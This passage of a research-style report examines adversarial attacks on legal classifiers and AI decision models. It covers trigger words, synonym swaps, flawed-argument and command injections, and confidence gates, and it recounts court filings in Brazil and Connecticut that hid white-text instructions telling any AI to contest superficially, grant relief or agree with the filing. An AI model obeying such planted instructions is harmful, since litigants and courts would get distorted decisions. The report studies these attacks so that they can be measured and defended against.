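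The attack could also make the classifier flag fair clauses as unfair. Adding "agree tankage bound through cloud terms 2016 laws" to the start of each fair clause lowered the score on those clauses from 97.7 to 9.0 per cent. A trader has no obvious reason to want harmless clauses flagged, although a contract full of false positives might exhaust the official who has to review it.

Many of the triggers for unfair clauses consist of courtroom vocabulary, such as "witness should testify" and "admissible in evidence". Terms of service rarely discuss witnesses, but the court cases in LEGAL-BERT's pretraining data often do. The classifier had probably learned to recognise the typical language of unfair clauses, and a few words strongly associated with another branch of law were enough to outweigh it. This is consistent with labels that can mostly be predicted by recognising a clause's subject.

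It is less clear that the correct labels for the altered clauses stayed the same. One clause excluded liability for "damages that result from a may vote against non-material breach". A judge might ignore the stray words and assess the exclusion as before, or might find the sentence unintelligible, and the trader would then lose the term it was trying to protect. Xu and colleagues did not ask lawyers how they would read the altered clauses, so we don't know how many of the classifier's changed predictions came from edits that left the correct label intact. A company that published such sentences would also look careless or suspicious. The experiment is better evidence of how the classifier responds to wording than of what a competent drafter would try.

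### Clues in the training data

The gradient search needs the classifier's internal numbers, which a consumer authority would not hand out. A second experiment dropped that requirement. Xu and colleagues looked for words in the training contracts that tended to occur in fair clauses, and used eight of them as a trigger. They ranked the words by local mutual information, usually defined as

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

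for a word $w$ and a label $l$. The logarithm on its own is called pointwise mutual information, and it measures how much more common the label is when the word is present. It favours rare words. Suppose one word occurs ten times, always in fair clauses, and another occurs 1,000 times, 950 of them in fair clauses. With 89.5 per cent of clauses fair overall, the first word scores 0.11 and the second only 0.06. Multiplying by $p(w,l)$, the share of the data in which word and label occur together, reverses the order and puts the common word about 50 times higher.

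In the attack, the eight words with the highest pointwise scores, among them "berlin", "android" and "pc", lowered the classifier's accuracy from 80 to about 76 per cent. The eight with the highest local scores lowered it to about 60 per cent. They were "information", "payment", "must", "provide", "person", "license", "rights" and "please".

This weaker attack may matter more in practice. Anyone who has the training data can repeat it by counting words, and the CLAUDETTE data are public. The words are also ordinary contract language. Xu and colleagues inserted them as a bare string, which reads oddly, but a drafter could spread them through a sentence that makes sense, for instance by asking customers to "please provide" payment information before announcing that the company may close their accounts. Whether the attack would still work in that form is untested. The Polish register of prohibited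 clauses would have been less useful to such a drafter because it listed only unlawful wording, which shows which phrases to avoid but not which ones mark a clause as harmless.

### Whether people notice

Xu and colleagues also tested whether human readers could spot the triggers. They recruited 19 people from their own circle, who varied in age, command of English and legal experience. Each question showed four sentences from terms of service, and participants had to pick the modified one. One control question contained no modified sentence. The researchers recorded answers and response times, assuming that people take longer to spot a more natural insertion.

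On average, participants' accuracy was 21 per cent higher for triggers with fragments and markers than for triggers without them, and they answered 19 per cent faster. More than 90 per cent identified the triggers that contained a marker or an obviously broken word, and some said that apparent spelling mistakes stood out in a legal text. The eight common words from the training data were easier to find than one of the two kinds of gradient trigger of the same length and harder to find than the other.

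With 19 people, one person's answer moves a result by about five percentage points. If 17 of them spot a trigger, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the wider population runs from about 67 to 99 per cent. The study can support the broad finding that broken words make a trigger noticeable, but it is too small to show which triggers are easier to spot. It also can't show whether lawyers do better than other readers, because each group would have contained only a handful of people. Xu and colleagues call it an initial exploration and attribute the lack of a clear pattern in response times to the sample size.

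The setting probably made detection easier than it would be in real life, where a customer scrolling past a contract isn't looking for tampering. Participants knew from the instructions that someone had tampered with the text, and they had to search only four sentences, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

### Synonyms in court cases

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, attacked four classifiers on three collections of court cases. For European cases, the classifiers decide whether there was any violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. For US Supreme Court cases, they sort each case into one of 14 subject areas. For Supreme Court of India cases, they predict whether the court accepted at least one of the petitions. Average case length ranges from about 1,600 words in the European collection to more than 5,800 in the American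 one. Three of the classifiers read only the last 512 tokens of a case, while the fourth, H-BERT, reads the whole text in overlapping chunks.

Their attack changes existing words and adds none. It first finds the words that matter most to the classifier by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the score for the correct label falls. It then replaces those words with near-synonyms until the label flips. A separate program compares the altered text with the original and rejects it if their similarity falls below 0.5. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters, so the threat model more closely resembles an attack on a public web service.

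The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on the ordinary test cases and then on 1,000 altered ones.

| Classifier | Human rights violation | US subject area | Indian petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.2 → 33.1 | 68.3 → 36.4 | 67.2 → 22.6 |
| LEGAL-BERT | 83.4 → 36.3 | 76.5 → 41.7 | 63.4 → 25.3 |
| RoBERTa | 79.3 → 36.1 | 71.7 → 41.9 | 71.3 → 38.9 |
| H-BERT | 81.0 → 39.2 | 78.0 → 43.2 | 74.9 → 37.2 |

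On the two tasks with only two possible answers, every classifier's accuracy fell well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so the edits were pushing classifiers toward the wrong answer, not just obscuring the text. Raj and Devi write that H-BERT lost the least accuracy because it reads the whole case, but their figures support this only for the human rights cases. RoBERTa lost less on the Indian cases, and H-BERT's loss was the largest by a very small margin on the American ones. Reading more of the document does not seem to be enough to protect a classifier.

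These falls probably overstate what a litigant could achieve. A similarity of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, and Baral's work on Quebec statutes shows that similarity scores barely change when "must" becomes "may". One published example replaces "failed to tell" with "faulted to tell", which is bad English. The original sentence was already corrupted, with "could not" appearing as "companyld number", apparently after a careless search-and-replace. Raj and Devi used software to check meaning and report no review by lawyers. The texts are also published court cases, whose wording the parties don't control, whereas a real attacker would be rewriting a filing before any judge had summarised the facts.

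Raj and Devi ran these attacks to motivate adversarial training, in which a classifier also learns from attacked texts.

### Attacks since 2023

Later work has made attacks on text classifiers stronger, though little of it uses legal text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a method that needs only the classifier's output scores. It starts with 60 versions of a text, each with up to five changed words, and combines and alters the most successful ones for up to 20 rounds. Its best result on standard non-legal benchmarks reduced accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 per cent. An earlier method reduced it to 27.6 per cent, but the new method changed nearly twice as many words.

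The program chooses replacements by hiding a word and looking for others that fit the surrounding context, which would be a problem in a contract. Singh and colleagues illustrate how it stores its changes by turning "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty". "May" fits the same context as "shall", so an attack of this kind could be counted as successful even if it had reversed a clause's legal effect.

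Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to make triggers read more naturally. They kept only common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun, and penalised strings that another language model found improbable. On film reviews, their triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91 per cent to as little as 4 per cent. One trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that opens with those words is arguably negative, so the classifier's new label may have been correct. Natural triggers for contracts could have the same problem. Reassuring phrases about the customer's legal rights might lower a clause's "unfair" score, but some of them would also give the customer those rights.

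Experiments on legal tasks have mostly moved on to general-purpose language models. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) altered characters and words in legal tasks given to small Llama models and Google's Gemini Flash, and found that the models remained vulnerable across languages. *J&H* (2025) added false opinions to a legal task, attributed to people of different standing. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.1 to 54.7 per cent when the opinion came from a "pupil" and to 47.8 per cent when it came from a "judge". *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) inserted legally irrelevant distractions into cases where the model had to name the applicable statute. Telling the model to reason step by step, or showing it worked examples, made it only slightly more robust.

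Older attacks, which only edit wording, may be becoming less effective. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that such edits barely change the output of a decision model from that year. However, this is only one model, and deployed contract detectors are often BERT-family models, like those defeated by Xu and colleagues and by Raj and Devi.

### How well current models detect unfair clauses

The score of 80.1 per cent is for one classifier from 2022, and scores in later studies have not simply risen from there. Panarelli and colleagues used the 142 contracts to compare fine-tuned classifiers with seven open language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to detect unfairness and name its category. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels and so gives rare categories equal weight. A version of LEGAL-BERT reached 77.9 per cent, and the best prompted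 model, Qwen-32B, reached 72 per cent. The smaller prompted models did much worse, often because they flagged sentences unrelated to any of the categories. The fine-tuned classifiers were also about 1,000 times faster.

A prompted model's performance depends heavily on its instructions. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator*, used training, development and test sets of the same sizes as those in the 2022 attack. The small model Llama-3-8B scored a macro-F1 of 53 per cent when the prompt simply asked whether the clause was fair or unfair to the consumer. Always answering "fair" would score about 47 per cent. Automatic rewriting of the instructions raised the score to 74 per cent, still below the 85 per cent the paper reports for a fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT.

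Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, tested larger commercial models without training them on the task. OpenAI's o3-mini caught 91 per cent of the unfair clauses, but only 43 per cent of the clauses it flagged were unfair (its precision). GPT-4o caught 89 per cent, with a precision of 29 per cent. The study reports F1 scores of 89 per cent for a fine-tuned BERT and 58 per cent for o3-mini, and concludes that full fine-tuning works best. The two scores are not comparable, because the reported results imply that about half the clauses in BERT's test were unfair but only 11 per cent in o3-mini's, and precision falls when unfair clauses are scarce. If o3-mini's test had been evenly balanced, its F1 score would be about 88 per cent, almost level with BERT's.

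Unfair clauses are scarce in the contracts a consumer authority would realistically screen. In a contract of 200 clauses with 22 unfair ones, o3-mini's rates would mean about 20 correct flags, 27 false flags and two misses. Ioannou and colleagues found the opposite tendency in other prompted models, which leaned towards neutral or positive answers when judging fairness. In contract screening, that would produce false negatives. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and its instructions, so an authority can't assume that a prompted model will err on the side of caution.

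Models classify terms better with more specific instructions and with training. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) looked for unfavourable financial terms on shopping sites. GPT-4o's F1 score was 61.4 per cent with a simple instruction, 82.5 with a detailed list of the types of term, and 94.6 after fine-tuning. *Did I really agree to that?* reports an F1 score of 73 per cent for a fine-tuned classifier and a worse result for GPT-4 Turbo on a related task with sentences from terms of service and privacy policies.

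The detection task is still used as a benchmark. *KDASO* (2026), for instance, includes the unfair-terms task from LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. However, few results cover the newest models. In *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, Wardas (2026) compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an experimental DeepSeek model with the older GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The reasoning models were better at repairing invalid clauses with few changes but less precise than GPT-4.1 at finding them.

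## Attack experiments on language models that return decisions

In September 2026 TypeSafe launched Jev, the first of the decision models. A developer using Jev supplies the question and the permitted answers along with each text. Adding a short, bad argument for the wrong answer usually changes Jev's answer, but replacing words with synonyms seldom does, although synonym replacement badly degraded the performance of the court-case classifiers that Raj and Devi attacked.

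### Searching for a wrong answer

*JevAdvBench* tests Jev with 862 questions and twelve attack methods. The questions come from 71 scenarios, such as sorting customer-support requests and moderating posts. There are 334 yes-or-no questions, 357 that require choosing one option from a list and 171 that require choosing a level on a scale. The attacker writes part of the text that Jev judges, such as a note attached to an insurance claim. They can send Jev multiple drafts and see the resulting probabilities, but they can't look inside the model.

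For most of the methods, the search runs in rounds:

1. The program sends Jev the unaltered question twice and attacks it only if both answers are right.
2. A second language model, DeepSeek Flash, receives the question, the correct answer and the results so far, and proposes 24 edits.
3. The program sends each edited version to Jev and records how far the answer has moved from the correct one.
4. The program keeps the best edit and starts another round. It stops when Jev is clearly wrong or when the budget runs out, which is between 64 and 1,024 queries depending on the method.

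This attack is adaptive, meaning it uses the target's responses to improve. In a sample of 465 attacks, the first proposed edit worked 13.1 per cent of the time and the full search worked 43.2 per cent of the time. A test that tried only one ready-made edit per question would have missed more than two-thirds of the successes.

Jev does not always give the same answer to the same request, so some apparent successes could be due to chance. The researchers therefore sent each original and each altered version three more times. They counted a success only if at least two answers to the original were right and at least two answers to the altered version were wrong. Four of the 2,388 answers to unaltered questions (0.17 per cent) were wrong. This is the noise floor, the rate at which decisions turn wrong without any change to the text.

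The floor is low partly because the researchers measured it on questions that Jev had just answered correctly twice. It is therefore the right baseline for these attacks, but it does not measure how consistent Jev is in general. For *DecisionRobust*, a second benchmark for decision models, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran each unaltered request eight times. The share of requests that went wrong at least once ranged from zero to 10 per cent across 16 groups of tasks. If an attacker gets many tries, the unaltered request should be rerun as many times to set the baseline.

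Jev also supplied the reference answers for 586 of the 862 questions, in each case the answer it gave consistently over ten runs. Three other language models labelled the questions without seeing any answers, and their labels matched nearly all of Jev's, so clear errors are probably rare. But Jev's accuracy of 92.9 per cent before the attacks is inflated, because it is measured largely against Jev's own answers. And where Jev and the other three models all gave the same wrong answer, an attack that corrected Jev would count as a success.

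### Which edits changed Jev's answers

An edit can also change the correct answer, so a changed decision is not always an error. Language models reviewed all 7,802 final edits and kept the 5,586 that seemed to leave the correct answer unchanged. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this review, and the median number of queries per successful search.

| Edit | Before review (%) | After review (%) | Queries |
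|---|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 41.2 | 24.1 | 578 |
| Synonyms | 27.5 | 9.1 | 109 |
| Paraphrased sentence | 10.4 | 8.0 | 18 |
| Irrelevant background | 75.9 | 67.4 | 24 |
| Somebody's opinion of the answer | 63.5 | 57.5 | 24 |
| Flawed argument | 79.6 | 77.2 | 24 |
| Command to ignore the task | 93.1 | 92.0 | 24 |
| Fake notice from an administrator | 86.1 | 86.1 | 24 |
| Command inside an answer option | 21.8 | 21.1 | 20 |
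| Reordered options | 2.4 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Reordered evidence (25 questions) | 72.0 | 72.0 | 107 |
| Added options that are nearly right | 38.4 | 8.3 | 8 |
| All methods | 55.1 | 46.3 | 24 |

The overall rate of 46.3 per cent depends on how many attacks of each kind the benchmark contains, but an attacker can choose which kind to use. At least one of the twelve methods worked on 91.5 per cent of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, although three of the methods require access to the answer options, which a litigant or trader would not normally have.

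A short flawed argument was enough to change Jev's answer to one of the questions. A customer asked, "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?", and Jev had to choose whether a complete answer must contain a limit, a balance, a location or a refund. It chose the limit with a confidence of 1.00, and misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases did not change its choice. The attack then added that the answer must be a number, that the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, and that the direct answer is therefore the balance. Jev switched to the balance with a confidence of at least 0.96.

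That passage contains no commands. Only 17 of the 536 flawed arguments contained typical command phrases such as "you must", and the rest succeeded 77.6 per cent of the time. But some of them may have worked more through false statements than bad logic, since the search rules allowed misleading claims.

The review is the weakest part of the experiment. As a check, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled 52 edits. The first stage of the review agreed with its labels at a kappa of only 0.14, and the later, stricter stages at about 0.4. If every edit that the review rejected counts as a failed attack, the overall success rate drops to 32.3 per cent.

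In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack by adding natural-sounding background details to questions for four decision systems, including Jev. With at most 64 tries per question, they changed 61.4 to 73.2 per cent of each system's correct decisions to a wrong answer they had picked in advance. Three human annotators read each of 250 successful additions, and for 91.6 per cent of them, a majority found the text natural and the correct answer unchanged. The high rates for added text in *JevAdvBench* are therefore unlikely to be mainly an artefact of machine review.

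### Why flawed arguments matter in law

A command telling a model to ignore its task has no place in a court filing, so a court could forbid such commands or use software to detect them. It can't forbid argument, because every filing argues for a result, and when two parties disagree on a point, at least one of them is arguing for the wrong result. Software that searches for injected commands also largely misses false claims that contain no instructions, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026).

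A court could also run into this weakness without any attacker. Suppose a program that triages applications by urgency receives one saying that the hearing is six weeks away, that lost time can never be recovered, and that the matter is therefore urgent. The first two statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the same could be said of every case on the list. People write like this in good faith. If the program responds as Jev did to the question about virtual cards, it will give priority to the applicants who assert urgency most fluently, and those who only state their facts will wait longer.

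Presentation affects decision models even when nobody has added an argument. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had 14 models pick the better of two answers. When the worse answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points for Jev and by 15 to 33 points for the other 13 models.

The effect may well be smaller in real filings. The added passages in *JevAdvBench* were 30 to 180 words long and the question about virtual cards is only ten, so the argument made up most of what Jev read. One bad paragraph in a 5,000-word filing would be a much smaller share of the text, and the other side may have answered it. A bare assertion may also fail to change the decision. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which planted comments claiming that somebody had already audited the code made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-review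 models. The successful arguments in *JevAdvBench* came from a search against Jev, which most litigants won't run, though it would take only 24 queries.

Results are also harder to score in legal work. A tester can easily see that an account balance doesn't answer the question about cards. But the parties to a case may disagree about whether an argument in a filing is flawed, so a tester would need lawyers to confirm that the added paragraph shouldn't change the label.

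### The confidence gate under attack

*JevAdvBench* also tested a confidence gate, which automates confident decisions and sends the rest to staff. It set the threshold at 0.8 and used questions that Jev had answered correctly with at least that confidence before the attack. It left out yes-or-no questions, for which Jev gives a probability but no separate confidence.

Without an attack, 99.4 per cent of the answers still passed the gate when the researchers sent the questions again, and none of those was wrong. Under attack, 58.7 per cent passed, and 23.5 per cent of the answers that passed were wrong:

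$$0.587 \times 0.235 = 0.138$$

Out of 1,000 attacked requests, the service would carry out 587 decisions, 138 of them wrong, and send the other 413 to staff. Some people would get a wrong decision that nobody reviews, and staff would have to handle cases that the service would otherwise have settled correctly. Someone who wanted to slow an agency down could attack it just to create this extra work.

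These figures assume that every request is an attack. If one request in ten were an attack and the rest had the same error and referral rates as the unaltered questions, 1,000 requests would produce about 14 wrong automatic decisions and 47 referrals to staff. With no attacks, they would produce no wrong automatic decisions and six referrals.

The average again includes methods that a determined attacker wouldn't use. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it.

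| Edit | Passed the gate (%) | Wrong among those that passed (%) | Wrong automatic decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 78.6 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Somebody's opinion | 37.2 | 41.0 | 153 |
| Irrelevant background | 41.5 | 56.3 | 234 |
| Flawed argument | 33.3 | 81.6 | 272 |
| Fake administrator notice | 32.1 | 95.7 | 307 |
| Command to ignore the task | 42.1 | 98.1 | 413 |

The gate works well against synonym substitutions because Jev's confidence drops before its answers become wrong. It fails against arguments and commands. When a question contained a flawed argument, the gate sent two-thirds of the answers to a person. Four in five of the answers it let through were wrong, so high confidence on such a question is a sign that the attack has worked.

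A stricter gate reduces the errors but leaves more cases for staff. At a threshold of 0.99, only 37.7 per cent of attacked requests passed, and 7.9 per cent of those were wrong. Per 1,000 attacked requests, that is about 30 wrong decisions and 623 cases left for staff. The error count may be too low, because the search stopped once Jev was wrong by a modest margin. An attacker who knew about the gate would keep searching for changes that raised Jev's confidence in the wrong decision.

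Other models failed in different ways. Kev-4B, a small open model, mostly lost confidence. Of its answers, 51 per cent passed the confidence threshold and 4.8 per cent of those were wrong, so an office using it would have made few bad decisions and referred about half its cases. Decider-4B stayed confident, and 78.5 per cent of its answers passed. Of those, 42.5 per cent were wrong, so about a third of the attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic decision. The same threshold would therefore give very different protection on different models.

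### What a label check removes

Lan and colleagues attacked Jev on 1,332 test items, using eight existing tools that change letters, words or sentences, and a method for altering sensor readings. The tasks included spotting spam, judging how well products matched a search and routing customers' requests. On 69.7 per cent of the items that Jev had answered correctly, at least one edit made its answer wrong.

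They then gave the edited items to two other models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the reference answers. When an attack counted only if both models still gave the original answer, the success rate fell to 36.6 per cent. On a task about negation, where the model has to pick the passage that fits a query, the rate fell from 98 to 20 per cent. Most of the apparent successes there may have been edits that changed or blurred the passage's meaning.

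A check like this can make two kinds of error. If an edit causes errors in the two checking models as well as in Jev, the check discards a real attack. If an edit changes the meaning and neither checking model detects this, the check keeps a false success. Baral's results on Quebec statutes suggest that the second error would be common in legal texts. The 36.6 per cent figure is better than 69.7 per cent, but it is still an estimate.

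In *JevAdvBench* too, the effect of the review depended on the kind of edit. The review cut the success rate by almost four-fifths for edits that added nearly correct options and by two-thirds for synonyms, but barely changed it for flawed arguments and commands. A proper check might also substantially reduce the success rates of Raj and Devi's synonym attacks on court cases.

### Resistance to one attack and not another

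Lan and colleagues sent the edits they had made for Jev, unchanged, to five other decision models. They also tested all six models with short commands placed after the text, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. The table gives the percentage of items on which at least one attempt turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Model | Edits, before label check | Edits, after label check | Commands in the text |
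|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7 | 36.6 | 46.3 |
| KEV | 49.1 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 | 12.5 | 57.2 |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 | 12.8 | 67.2 |
| Bosun | 38.9 | 22.5 | 45.9 |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 | 19.5 | 16.5 |

AutoTrust and OpenJEV were the most resistant to rewording but the least resistant to commands. An authority that chose a model by testing only for rewording would therefore have picked one of the two most vulnerable to commands.

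The researchers then selected 141 edits and 374 commands and ran them on 30 models. The 24 models that had played no part in the selection all made errors. Only 11.4 per cent of the edits worked on GLiNER2.5, a small model, but 55.3 per cent of the commands did. It performed poorly even without attacks, answering only about half of the unaltered questions correctly. The accuracy of a decision service from OpenAI fell from 91.4 to 77.9 per cent on the edits and from 85.3 to 57.2 per cent on the commands. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how often an ordinary attack would work because the researchers favoured attacks that had already fooled several models.

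### Attacks that carry over to other models

Braun and Matthes expected some safety from keeping their detector of void clauses out of companies' reach. Attacks that transfer between models weaken that protection, because a trader who can't query the authority's model can run the search against a public one and submit the result.

*JevAdvBench* sent the attacks found against Jev to eight open models, once each. They reversed between 34.0 and 51.7 per cent of those models' correct decisions, about as many as on Jev. Success depended heavily on the type of edit. Flawed arguments succeeded on 55 to 96 per cent of questions, compared with 77.2 per cent on Jev, and were the strongest method on five of the eight models. The success rate of character changes fell from 24.1 per cent on Jev to between 6.7 and 12.7 per cent on the open models. Lan and colleagues saw a similar drop with Charmer, their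 strongest editing tool. Among edits that had passed the label check, it succeeded on 93.1 per cent of items on Jev and on 12.9 to 28.2 per cent on the other five models.

A plausible explanation is that misspellings exploit how one model splits up words, while arguments exploit a tendency that many models share. If so, secrecy protects an authority quite well against misspellings but hardly at all against arguments. The open models might also do worse than these figures suggest, because nobody searched for attacks on them directly.

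Evidence from other settings on whether attacks transfer between models is mixed. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which 50 to 63 per cent of attacks transferred between open models used to grade texts. *FlipJev* (2026), which looks for universal triggers for decision models, mentions a study of 13 open models in which attack strings of that kind transferred poorly and inconsistently.

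### Do larger models distrust a command?

General-purpose models with no special precautions can readily follow instructions inserted into their input. In *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025), Guo, Huang and colleagues put a line at the top of a PDF telling the model to skip the question and answer "False". GPT-4o then answered that 1 + 2 = 3 was false. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that an inserted instruction to award full marks raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale when the grading prompt contained no protection.

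Recent large models resist attack much better in at least one test. Subramanian appended a "note to the evaluator" to the worse of two answers and measured how often this turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The rate was 2.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 0.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, but 77.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Rates for the 14 decision models ranged from zero to 49 per cent, and five of these models were as resistant as the large ones. Mercury-Decide, the most vulnerable decision model, was among the most accurate on ordinary comparisons.

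The test can't show whether large models ignore such a note or have learned to penalize it as a sign of cheating, because both would lead to the same verdict. Attaching the note to the *better* answer would distinguish the two, since a model that penalizes the note would sometimes decide against that answer. This matters in court because, if a model marks down any text that contains a command, a party could lose because its filing quoted one as evidence.

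The closest evidence that a model gives less weight to text that looks like an attack comes from Jev, which is not a large general-purpose model. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, inserted malicious content into 510 cases where Jev had to choose an action for a software agent. Phrases that announced an override made the content less influential. Jev chose the attacker's action 1.8 per cent of the time, or 3.5 per cent after an adaptive search. Commands in *JevAdvBench* had a 92 per cent success rate, but the tasks differ. Wu and Lim also found that the few successes tended to occur where Jev had already been undecided or where the attacker controlled more of the text. A success rate for "prompt injection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the document the attacker wrote and how clear the right answer was.

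Larger models are not generally more robust either. Lan and colleagues tested several versions of the same decision models on their 374 commands, some of which they placed in the developer's question instead of the text. The accuracy of OneJev with four billion parameters fell from 77.5 to 39.3 per cent, and that of the version with 27 billion fell from 89.6 to 8.3 per cent. KEV showed the same pattern. *JevAdvBench* compared a decision model with a version that had further training and could reason before answering, and commands worked 7.5 percentage points more often on the second. Models that are better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow an attacker's commands. Among models used for grading, Al Masoud and colleagues report attack success rates of 27 to 44 per cent for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and 50 to 68 per cent for open models, but these models are now old. In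 another study they cite, changing only the template of the grading prompt shifted robustness by up to 40 points.

### Tests on legal questions

Both benchmarks draw mainly on web services and software agents, so they don't provide a success rate for contracts or filings. Tests that use legal questions suggest that some of the baselines would be worse.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned real cases into 500 questions, each giving the facts and both sides' arguments and asking who should win. They put identical questions repeatedly to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, using the setting that makes output most predictable. All three models sometimes changed the winner. These are older models that answer in prose, but the questions are hard in the way that contested cases are, and a noise floor of 0.17 per cent on them would be surprising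 even for Jev. A party can also exploit instability without any skill, by resubmitting the same application. If a program wrongly accepts an application 5 per cent of the time and allows resubmission, ten identical attempts have a 40 per cent chance of getting through, provided the errors are independent.

The wording of the question can affect a model's decision, as can the wording of the document. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested several models on the same legal interpretation problems, using nine phrasings that each required the answer "covered" or "not covered". No model was consistent. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine phrasings on only five items, and one version of Llama did so on three. A Llama model split five to four on 33 items. The study warns of "prompt shopping", where somebody with a stake in the outcome rephrases the question until the model gives the answer they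 want. The attacker here is the person asking the question, perhaps a lawyer who wants to cite a model's interpretation of a disputed word, so checking the document for tampering would not detect the attack.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) comes closer to what a skilled drafter might try. It uses a language model to rewrite the legal context of a question so that a wrong answer looks more plausible. The rewrite can change dates, change who a provision covers or add related material that misleads the reader, but it must still read as a valid legal text and may not state or endorse the wrong answer. However, such changes can alter the law that applies. If the rewrite moves a statute's start date to after a contract was signed, the statute may no longer govern the contract, and a model would then be right to change its answer. A lawyer would have to answer each rewritten question before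 anyone could count the model's new answer as a mistake.

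## Manipulation observed in courts and hiring

In 2026, courts in Brazil and Connecticut found hidden instructions to AI systems in filings. Job applicants have been hiding text in their résumés since at least 2019, mostly to add qualifications. None of these cases establishes that the hidden text changed a court's decision or got anyone hired.

### The Parauapebas case

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a routine claim for severance pay, overtime and hazard pay. The worker's petition contained an instruction, in white capitals on a white page, for any artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other instructions it had been given. The court fined the worker's two lawyers 10 per cent of the sum in dispute, about R$84,250 (US$16,000).

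Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* describes the judgment in detail and explains why the trick can work. A PDF stores each letter along with its colour and size. Most AI systems extract only the letters, so white text reaches the model as ordinary text. Anyone can check this by copying a whole page into a plain text editor.

Accounts differ on how the hidden sentence was found. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, a generative tool that helps staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings. A federal judge who has worked on AI for the country's judicial council told BBC News Brasil the same, in a report carried by Correio Braziliense. The US law firm Jones Walker adds in a Mondaq commentary that Galileu stopped the passage before the language model processed it. But according to Sagin, the judge noticed formal anomalies in the document and revealed the words by changing the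 font colour. Both versions could be true if Galileu raised an alert and the judge then examined the file. Sagin also writes that Brazilian courts, judging by public documentation, rely mainly on human review and do not generally filter out hidden text. The case is therefore poor evidence of how reliably Galileu catches hidden commands.

Jones Walker describes the instruction as an attack on the court's AI, as does Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*. Its wording points at least as much to an AI used by the employer's side. In Brazilian procedure, the *contestação* is the defendant's answer to a claim, and judges don't write one. An order to "contest" superficially would make most sense to a program drafting that answer for the employer's lawyer. The employer never answered, and the worker won part of the claim by default. Taking the absence of harm into account, the judge set the fine at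 half the legal maximum, but held that the offence was complete once the document had been filed.

The lawyers disputed the fine and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI. A client may have good reason to fear that AI will misread their case, but the lawyers could have addressed that by openly asking for a human reader. The hidden sentence would have helped the client only by weakening the employer's defence.

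It is less certain that both lawyers were responsible. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) reports that the Pará bar suspended both for 30 days. In late May the bar lifted one suspension because a technical check had not confirmed that this lawyer had altered the electronic file, according to the Czech website Volny. The court had reasoned that lawyers are responsible for whatever they sign. A technical note from the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG (2026), calls hidden commands inherently intentional, unlike a false citation that a lawyer failed to check. That is a fair assumption about whoever typed the command, but it doesn't identify that person, and law firms share drafts and templates.

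### A petition against a bank

In a São Paulo case, a lawyer filed a petition in 2025 that contained concealed text written for triage. The text instructed any "AI agent" to grant free legal aid, grant urgent relief if the petition sought it, and summon the defendant, a bank, because all the documents were present. The court found the passage only in May 2026, at least four months after the filing.

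The court told BBC News Brasil that it had found the text through "adequate and supervised" use of its own AI tools. This is plausible, because a program that extracts all the text on a page also extracts hidden text. On 19 May the judge ordered the lawyer to explain. His firm replied that many people work on its documents and that it was investigating where the passage had come from. The report doesn't say whether any program had acted on the command, or whether the claimant had received what it asked for.

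### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. In a motion of 24 July 2026, he hid instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing.

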